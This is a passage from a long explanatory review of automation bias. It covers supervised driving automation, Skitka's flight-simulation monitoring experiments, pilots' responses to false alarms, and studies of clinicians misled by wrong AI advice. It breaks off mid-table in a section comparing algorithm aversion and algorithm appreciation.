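Waymo passed 250 million miles in 2026, but human drivers would average only about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles it had driven. To pass the test, Waymo could have had at most one fatal crash, and it had already had two. The company agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman estimates that it will need about 2 billion miles to do so.

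The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies instead on serious injuries and deaths combined. Waymos had three such crashes where 58 would be expected, which is strong evidence even if the benchmark is set considerably lower. The comparison would be misleading about deaths only if Waymos' rare severe crashes were unusually lethal. Liu suggests they might be, because robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts.

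### Drivers who supervise a car that drives

In most cars with automation, a person still has to watch the road and intervene. The driver-assistance systems sold to the public steer and brake under this supervision. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that these systems are a different type of technology from driverless cars.

An experiment at Volvo Cars tested whether drivers who supervise automation intervene when it fails. Trent Victor, who now directs safety research at Waymo, and his colleagues published the results in 2018. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered and braked reliably for about half an hour, then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Of these drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, a result that The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final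 say over AI* reports as almost 30% of participants. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Victor's group concluded that watching isn't enough if the driver expects the car to act. The figure may not apply to public roads, because people on a closed track may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe.

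American investigators have found similar failures in real crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The regulator concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently, had reached a similar conclusion about a fatal 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. These investigations show how supervision fails but don't give a crash rate, which would require the miles driven with Autopilot on and a matched group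 of drivers without it.

The best-known failure involved a professional supervisor. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator was looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up too late to prevent the crash.

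The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Trained supervisors may still prevent many crashes. In the IIHS study, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 1 of 41 reportable crashes with only an onboard supervisor, compared with 11 of 64 with no human driver. However, these figures are shares of crashes rather than crash rates, and the companies and places differ between the two groups. Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for supervised cars to compare with the rates for human drivers and driverless cars.

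### Why one record does not carry over to another

Suppose a system would crash *F* times per million miles if nobody intervened, and the driver prevents a share *c* of those crashes (her catch rate here). The supervised car then crashes *F*(1 − *c*) times per million miles, plus any crashes the driver causes by intervening wrongly.

Waymo's record is evidence about *F* for its cars on the streets where they operate, but not about *c*, because no passenger has to take over. The death in Tempe does not show that driverless cars are dangerous in general, because Uber was testing a system that it knew needed a supervisor.

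If a driver-assistance system would crash 100 times per million miles without supervision (*F* = 100), its driver would have to prevent about 96% of those crashes to match the human rate of 4.06. If engineers cut *F* to 20, she would have to prevent only about 80%. But she would then have to intervene only once in 50,000 miles instead of once in 10,000, and she may prevent a smaller share of the crashes as a result. If she prevents 70%, the car will crash 6 times per million miles, more often than if people drove it themselves.

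## Monitoring experiments with automated aids

Crash records leave out the machine failures that a supervisor corrected in time, so they don't show how often supervisors catch failures. In a laboratory, researchers decide when the machine fails, so they can count both the failures people catch and those they miss. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with an automated aid to students without one on the same simulated flight task. Skitka gives the details in her final report to NASA, which funded the work.

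Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol of their aircraft on a moving target with a joystick. They also watched four gauges and a map. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the matching button, but if three did so at once, they had to press a reset button instead. They also pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map. There were 100 such events in all.

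Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce 6 events and gave wrong instructions for 6 others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and map were always right. A student who kept checking the gauges and map could therefore have responded correctly to every event.

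| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students followed all six, and one followed none. The students with the aid still did better overall, because they gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on those where the aid failed.

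People often cite this experiment as showing that the unaided students did better. The abstract of the 1999 article states that they "out-performed" the others "on a monitoring task", which is true of the unannounced events but not of all 100 events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the high error rates on the faulty events but not the aided students' better total. Skitka's discussion mistakenly gives the aided students' accuracy on unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of 6 is 59%. The 65% matches the share of wrong instructions they followed.

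The scores on faulty events are not strictly comparable with the others. On unannounced events, pressing any button counted as correct because it showed that the student had noticed something. This may be why unaided students scored 97% on those events but only 82% on ordinary ones. Unaided students also seem to have received full marks on the six events with wrong instructions, presumably because they had no instructions to follow. But even at 82%, unaided students would have responded to 4.9 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 3.6 for students with the aid.

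### How many failures the aid could afford

The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events where it was right and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it was wrong. If students had behaved the same way at any failure rate, the two effects would have cancelled out when the aid was wrong on about 20% of events. That threshold rises to about 27% if unaided students would have scored only 82% on the events where the aid was wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cites a similar estimate that aids stop being worthwhile when they are right less than about 70% of the time. It adds that people who can see the raw information may still benefit from a less reliable aid.

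The aid alone would have been right on 88 events, so the students improved on it by less than one event in 100. They caught 47% of its errors but went wrong on 5.6% of the events it got right, probably in most cases because they pressed a button too late or pressed the wrong one. If they had caught the same share of its errors but gone wrong on more than 6.4% of the events it got right, they would have done worse than the aid alone.

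The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overestimating it was not why they followed it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. They also thought 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, and this feeling had a correlation of 0.66 with commission errors.

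Students who thought that the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. Skitka finds this contradictory because she treats a high estimate of the aid's failures as a sign that the student thought it reliable. It is surely a sign of distrust, which makes the result easy to explain. Students who distrust the aid watch the gauges more, and watching the gauges reveals more of the aid's failures.

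Skitka found no significant difference in how well the two groups tracked the target. Both groups also rated the task as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. Ignoring the gauges might have been sensible if it had left students more attention for the joystick, but these results don't suggest that it did.

### A second person and a warning

Skitka next tested whether a second person would help. She recruited 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs, all with an unreliable aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

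On average, pilots missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either kind of error. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Another is that both students were listening for the same announcements, so neither had a reason to look up when the aid was silent. The arithmetic may also have kept the second student too busy to help much.

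The students also received one of three kinds of training.

| What the researchers told them | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, because people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but it made no difference. None of the training reduced omission errors. This may be because an instruction can remind people of a warning, but when an announcement is missing, nothing on the screen reminds them.

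### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who follows an aid's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. In their view, weak bias resembles complacency and may amount to negligence. They find strong bias more troubling because the person knows of the contrary evidence but still treats the machine as the higher authority, which undermines her autonomy and her duty to exercise human judgement.

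Skitka tried to separate the two explanations in the 1990s by making sure people saw both sources. In one study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the first was normal and the second failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this situation. In each version, Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time) and whether an airport was near.

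Most students chose the more reliable source. When the two sources were equally reliable, students showed no significant preference. Skitka concluded that commission errors in her flight simulations came from people failing to look at the gauges. She found this encouraging because designers can make gauges more noticeable, whereas it would be much harder to stop people discounting what they see.

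The average hides some differences between people. Across the 18 choices, many students leaned moderately towards the computer, and about as many leaned towards the gauges. The first group may have had a form of strong bias that the second group cancelled out in the average.

The study also removed much of what might lead people to discount a gauge, because students had time to think and knew exactly how reliable each source was. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in earlier work by Skitka's group, people's belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted whether they followed computer advice that was contradicted by easily visible information. When the information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered far more. Both forms of bias may therefore be real, with strong bias appearing mainly when the contrary evidence is easy to see.

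Some errors fit neither category well. A person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, much as drivers in the Volvo experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at. An eye-tracker would show that she looked, but she would not be knowingly overriding the evidence.

Two more of Skitka's studies suggest that some commission errors have little to do with trust in machines. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half, the computer called for an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for the other half it was the reverse. Students in both groups chose to shut the reactor down about 68% of the time, so they favoured whichever source called for action. The preference was stronger when a mistaken decision to keep running could release radiation. In a similar study about a car with possible engine trouble, 69 students tended to stop the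 car in a safe neighbourhood but showed no such preference in a dangerous one.

In the flight simulations, every wrong instruction was to press a button, while the gauges often showed that students should do nothing. Some students may have pressed the button because acting felt safer than ignoring a warning. To separate this motive from automation bias, researchers would need an aid that sometimes wrongly advises people to do nothing.

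### Pilots and the false engine fire

Professional pilots have made similar errors. Skitka's engine question was modeled on a 1992 experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these crews shut it down, compared with 25% of crews who used a traditional checklist.

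In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

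The pilots' later answers make it hard to argue that they were following a sensible policy of treating every fire warning as real, but they don't show whether the pilots had checked the other indicators. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected in such an emergency but had not been there. A pilot who recalls seeing signs of a fire may never have looked, or may have looked and seen what he expected. Interviews after an accident have the same weakness.

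Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis of the data, and it may simply mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more.

Experience did not protect the pilots in this study either. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. This may be because they had seen the automation work correctly more often, though they may also have differed from the less experienced pilots in other ways.

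### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias mainly by how people divide their attention. A person who flies by hand while monitoring a reliable system gains more by attending to the flying, because the system usually works without intervention. In the experiments they reviewed, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated task for attention, and simple practice did not remove it. In one experiment, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they did the whole job by hand.

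People monitor an automated system more closely when its reliability changes over time. They can settle into rarely checking a system that always works equally well, but when reliability varies, they have to keep finding out how well the system is currently working, and complacency falls sharply. Designers can't easily use this as a remedy, because they would have to make a good system worse some of the time.

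Complacency can also grow through what Parasuraman and Manzey call learned carelessness. Suppose a system makes one error in 1,000 cases, and an operator skips 100 checks. There is about a 90% chance that the system was right every time, so she learns from experience that checking is a waste of effort. She may learn the same thing even when an error occurs, if nobody tells her about it. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge in the red zone returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, so a student who wasn't watching might never have known she had missed it.

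When people notice a failure, their trust drops sharply and then recovers slowly. An average over many failures can therefore hide how people respond to the first. Skitka's students met 12 faults in about 67 minutes, and their catch rate is an average over all of them. An airline pilot may meet only one serious failure in a career. The controllers' experiment, with its single late failure, is closer to that situation.

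This account is less convincing when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks such as reading X-rays for cancer and interpreting heart traces. The medical students in the prescribing experiment described earlier had no other task while they checked medicines, so competition between tasks can't explain their errors, though they may still have wanted to save effort.

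### What an hour in a simulator leaves out

Most of Skitka's results come from students who took part for course credit, so they lost nothing by missing a gauge. The studies of pilots make it unlikely that only students make these errors, but they don't show that pilots make them equally often. The students also knew that the gauges were never wrong. This made the results easy to score, but real operators have to allow for gauges that fail. If the gauges had been right only 90% of the time, it might sometimes have been better to trust the aid over them.

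As in the prescribing experiment, the researchers chose the failure rate, which largely determined whether students scored higher with the aid. If only 1 event in 100 had been faulty, students who did equally well on the ordinary events would have scored at least 93 with the aid, even if they had missed the fault, compared with about 82 without it. A more reliable aid looks much better by this calculation, but the calculation counts a missed map marker the same as a missed engine fire. We also can't use it to estimate how many rare faults people would catch, which is what an airline most needs to know.

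An hour is also too short for people to lose a skill. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who had studied operators of industrial processes, warned of this loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When engineers automate most of a job, operators are left with the parts that could not be automated and the exhausting work of monitoring the rest. They no longer practise the skills they will need when the machine fails, and it is likely to fail on the difficult cases. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

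Skitka's students had about ten minutes of practice, so they had little skill to lose. If Bainbridge is right, a pilot who has relied on an aid for ten years may do worse without it than one who never had it. An experiment that took the aid away for a day would then overestimate how much it had improved the first pilot's work, because some of the difference would come from skill she had lost by relying on it.

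## Clinicians given wrong advice by a machine

In Skitka's flight simulations, anyone who looked at the gauges could see that the aid was wrong. A doctor who doubts a machine's reading of a scan has to read the scan herself and may also get it wrong. To find out how much damage wrong advice does in medicine, researchers therefore need to know how well clinicians do without advice.

In the usual experiment, researchers collect cases with known answers and attach advice to each one, making some of it wrong on purpose. They then compare clinicians' accuracy when the advice is wrong to their accuracy with no advice or with correct advice. The size of the measured effect depends on which comparison they use. If doctors are right in 70% of cases alone, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, then wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with no advice, but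 by 35 points compared with correct advice.

### Right decisions changed to wrong ones

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed the medical evidence and proposed counting negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the rates in the reviewed studies ranged from 6% to 11%.

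The share of negative consultations among all cases depends heavily on how often the machine errs. Suppose clinicians alone would be right in 80% of the cases where the machine is wrong, and its advice makes them give up half of those right answers. If the machine is wrong in 20% of cases, negative consultations make up 8% of all cases. If it is wrong in 5%, they make up only 2%, although the clinicians are just as easy to mislead.

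Rosbach and colleagues applied the measure to 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate. The researchers used a working AI and planted no errors. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many of the images came from different collections than the one they had trained it on.

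One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 (7%) of 560 assisted estimates, a wrong estimate from the AI led a participant to abandon a correct answer, which is called a negative consultation. In another 29, a correct estimate from the AI led a participant to correct a mistake. Switching to the AI's side of the threshold therefore produced more errors than corrections, even though participants' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI's help.

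Some of those 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day might well estimate 26% two weeks later, and the study had no group that repeated the task without advice, so it could not measure how often this happens.

Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images. Negative consultations were equally common with and without this time pressure (19 each), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 points without it. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

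In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a language model's natural errors misled radiologists. Two junior radiologists classified deposits in 400 neck arteries from written MRI reports, first alone and later with the model's help. Of their 800 classifications, 33 (4.1%) were right alone and wrong with the AI. Only about 494 (62%) had been right alone, so roughly 7% of the right answers became wrong. More than 200 wrong answers became right. Most of the new errors were in borderline cases or cases with ambiguously worded reports.

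### Planted errors in mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted errors at a much higher rate in *Automation bias in mammography*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

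| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the experiment did not measure their accuracy without one. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right suggestions raised it by 20. If they would have been right 75% of the time, the drop was 55 points and the gain was 5.

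The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms (70%). At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would have been right on about 71% of them and the inexperienced ones on about 62%. The inexperienced group would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did measure an unaided baseline, in an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers typically found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The cancers they missed with the AI count as omission errors, since the AI had marked nothing. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that at least some of these errors came from where they looked rather than how they judged what they saw. The study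 was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline, while right advice reportedly made a correct decision ten times as probable. A tenfold increase in probability is possible only if the professionals were right at most 10% of the time alone, so the figure is probably an odds ratio. If so, someone who is right half the time alone would be right about 91% of the time with correct advice.

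Wrong advice can also make doctors less accurate when they think it comes from a person. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and according to Sánchez their accuracy suffered to a similar extent.

### An AI for heart sounds that gets worse

A medical AI can also malfunction after months of working well, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used on. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether clinicians would notice. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training, and 11 were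 experienced doctors.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The others had to give their own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, and could revise it after seeing the recommendation.

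In the first block of ten sounds, participants were right 81% of the time. They would have done better by accepting everything the AI recommended. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. The AI was wrong about every sound in that block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. In the last three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working alone.

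The figures for people working alone come from the first answers of the group that had to answer before seeing the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues plot these figures without stating the percentages, but report that they did not change significantly from block to block.

Answering before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because some earlier trials of cognitive forcing had reduced over-reliance. The result gives no sign that answering first protects people, but it isn't good evidence of harm either, because with only 24 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap this large in a single block.

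Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

The trials don't seem to have included any feedback, so participants could detect the AI's decline mainly by noticing that they disagreed with it more often. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone will disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate in about 3 cases out of 10, and with an AI that is always wrong in about 8. But either the person or the AI could be wrong when they disagree, and many participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that answered first, people became less confident in their first answers even though those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

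The researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate, which makes their deference more reasonable than it looks. If that had been true, the AI would have been right in about 86% of its disagreements with the person in this example. The experiment therefore partly measures how people respond when they believe a false claim about reliability. Still, someone who disagrees with a machine in 8 cases out of 10 has good reason to doubt that claim.

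Two features of the design make the last block harder to interpret. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also paired each heart sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of this mismatch and the bad advice.

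Participants' first answers were no less accurate in the last block, although they gave them in the same fixed order and after hearing and seeing the same mismatched recordings. Tiredness and the mismatch therefore don't seem to have made the sounds much harder to classify. The mismatch could still have made people less sure of themselves, and so more willing to accept the AI's answer.

### Faulty advice from language models

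Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, to two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could see suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The other group saw the model's unaltered suggestions. According to the trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders didn't know which group a doctor was in.

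The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* presents voluntary use as the new question, because the doctors could decide whether to consult the model. Sánchez reports that the doctors given faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, so being free to ignore the model did not fully protect them.

This trial has no unaided baseline either, because the comparison group also had the model's advice. Sánchez adds that the trial included no untrained doctors. It therefore shows that bad advice can still influence doctors after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training made them less likely to follow it.

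In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes made by a model. Twenty-eight doctors at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They first gave a diagnosis without help, then saw ChatGPT's list of ten possible diagnoses, and then its reasoning. In a separate test on 158 patients, the best model's lists left out the right diagnosis about 30% of the time.

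The odds that a doctor's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high when the list left out the right diagnosis as when it included it (95% confidence interval from about 6 to almost 5,900). This figure counts answers that stayed the same together with answers that got worse, so it can't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that wrong output often misleads doctors. Doctors who ignored every list without the right diagnosis would have produced much the same result, because such a list is unlikely to improve anyone's answer.

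### When patients' results contradict the machine

Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, practising doctors often see what happens to their patients, which might help them discover that a machine is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 doctors recruited online. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctor saw each patient's result before deciding about the next.

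The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. At those rates, about five fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would recover than if they were treated as often as the "highly sensitive" ones. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. The doctors' average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

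The doctors' estimates of the drug's effect were nearly right for the patients they had undertreated but too optimistic for those they had almost always treated. One possible reason is that judging a drug requires knowing how patients do without it. The average doctor left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated but only about 3 of the "highly sensitive" ones, and so saw very little of how the second group would have recovered without the drug.

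The doctors had some excuse for continuing to believe the labels. With so few patients, recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups could easily have differed by 15 points by chance, so the results could not prove that the labels were meaningless. But the results did show fairly clearly that the drug helped the "less sensitive" patients, which was a good reason to treat more of them.

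The first experiment had no group of doctors who worked without labels, so we don't know how many patients they would have treated on their own judgement. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the doctors failed to realise this.

### Detection without AI after doctors have used it

Participants in the experiments above used the AI only briefly, so the results can't show the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned of. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for that loss in the records of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres began using it and in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

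The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association between the AI's introduction and lower detection remained after adjustment for other factors.

Sánchez found no other study that directly measured such a loss, and gives several reasons for caution about this one. Doctors and periods were not assigned at random, and the season, the mix of patients or other things may have differed between the two periods. The detection rate depends partly on how many patients have adenomas, so if fewer of the later patients had them, the rate would fall even if the doctors missed no more than before. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would help to rule this out.

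Even if the fall is real, it may reflect a change of habit. A doctor who has got used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may search less actively when it is off, and she could probably correct that quickly. If she had become worse at recognising adenomas, she would take longer to recover. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the same doctors again after several months without AI.

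A hospital would also have to weigh such a loss against the extra adenomas found with AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised detection rates by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A hospital that gained 9 points with AI and lost 6 without it would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than 40% of examinations. But doctors who have become worse at finding adenomas themselves may also catch fewer of those the AI misses.

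All 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas before they used AI, so the study provides no evidence about trainees who have AI from the start. Liu, Han and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for the danger that these trainees never develop the skill. They cite evidence that trainees who rely heavily on AI score lower on critical thinking, but this may be because weaker trainees rely on it more. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that asking doctors for their own answer before they see the AI's may help preserve their skills, even though it did not improve their accuracy in the heart-sound experiment.

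### Susceptibility and harm

| Study | Share of wrong advice | Unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of the last 40 mammograms | None |
| Taib and colleagues | Deliberately high | 71% of the cancers that the AI missed |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 10%, 40%, 50% and 100% in successive blocks | Stable, measured in one group |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% in one group, none planted in the other | None |
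| Vinas and colleagues | All labels meaningless | None in the first experiment |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Natural; large errors on about half of the images | Each participant's earlier estimates |
| Wang and colleagues | Natural; about 13% or 18%, depending on the model | 62% for junior radiologists, 77% for senior ones |

Sánchez notes that the error rate in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Researchers plant so many errors to keep the number of readings practical. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong, each radiologist would have had to read about 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

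Planting errors is a good way to measure susceptibility, or how likely a clinician is to err when the machine does. The harm in practice also depends on how often the machine errs and how much its correct advice helps. The readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. If an AI missed 10% of cancers in ordinary screening, and readers were equally susceptible there, they would miss about three more cancers in every 100. If the AI's prompts also helped them find four more among the other 90, they would still find more cancers overall. In a Swedish screening trial with over 100,000 women, readers with AI support found more cancers than standard double reading did.

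Clinicians may be more or less susceptible to wrong advice in practice than in experiments. They may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as explained earlier, in which case the experiments underestimate the problem. But participants know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so they may take less care than at work. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real system makes. Sánchez adds that researchers seldom design trials large enough to detect harm, so the lack of strong evidence of harm doesn't show that these systems are safe.

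Records of real patients can show what happens after a machine makes an error in ordinary use. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. These percentages appear to cover only the misread traces, so the number of patients harmed also depends on how often the computer misreads a trace.

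## When people accept and when they reject a machine's advice

Clinicians accepted the machine's reading for about a quarter of the heart traces it misread and overruled it for the rest. Experiments on why people accept or reject a machine's advice have produced two seemingly opposite results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than humans. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

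In Dietvorst and colleagues' main task, participants used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how successful business students would be. Some participants first made practice forecasts and saw their own errors, others saw a statistical model's errors, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose once whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was the better choice, because people's errors on this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's.

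Logg and colleagues asked people for an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise the estimate. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from people. The researchers found the same preference when people forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

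| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
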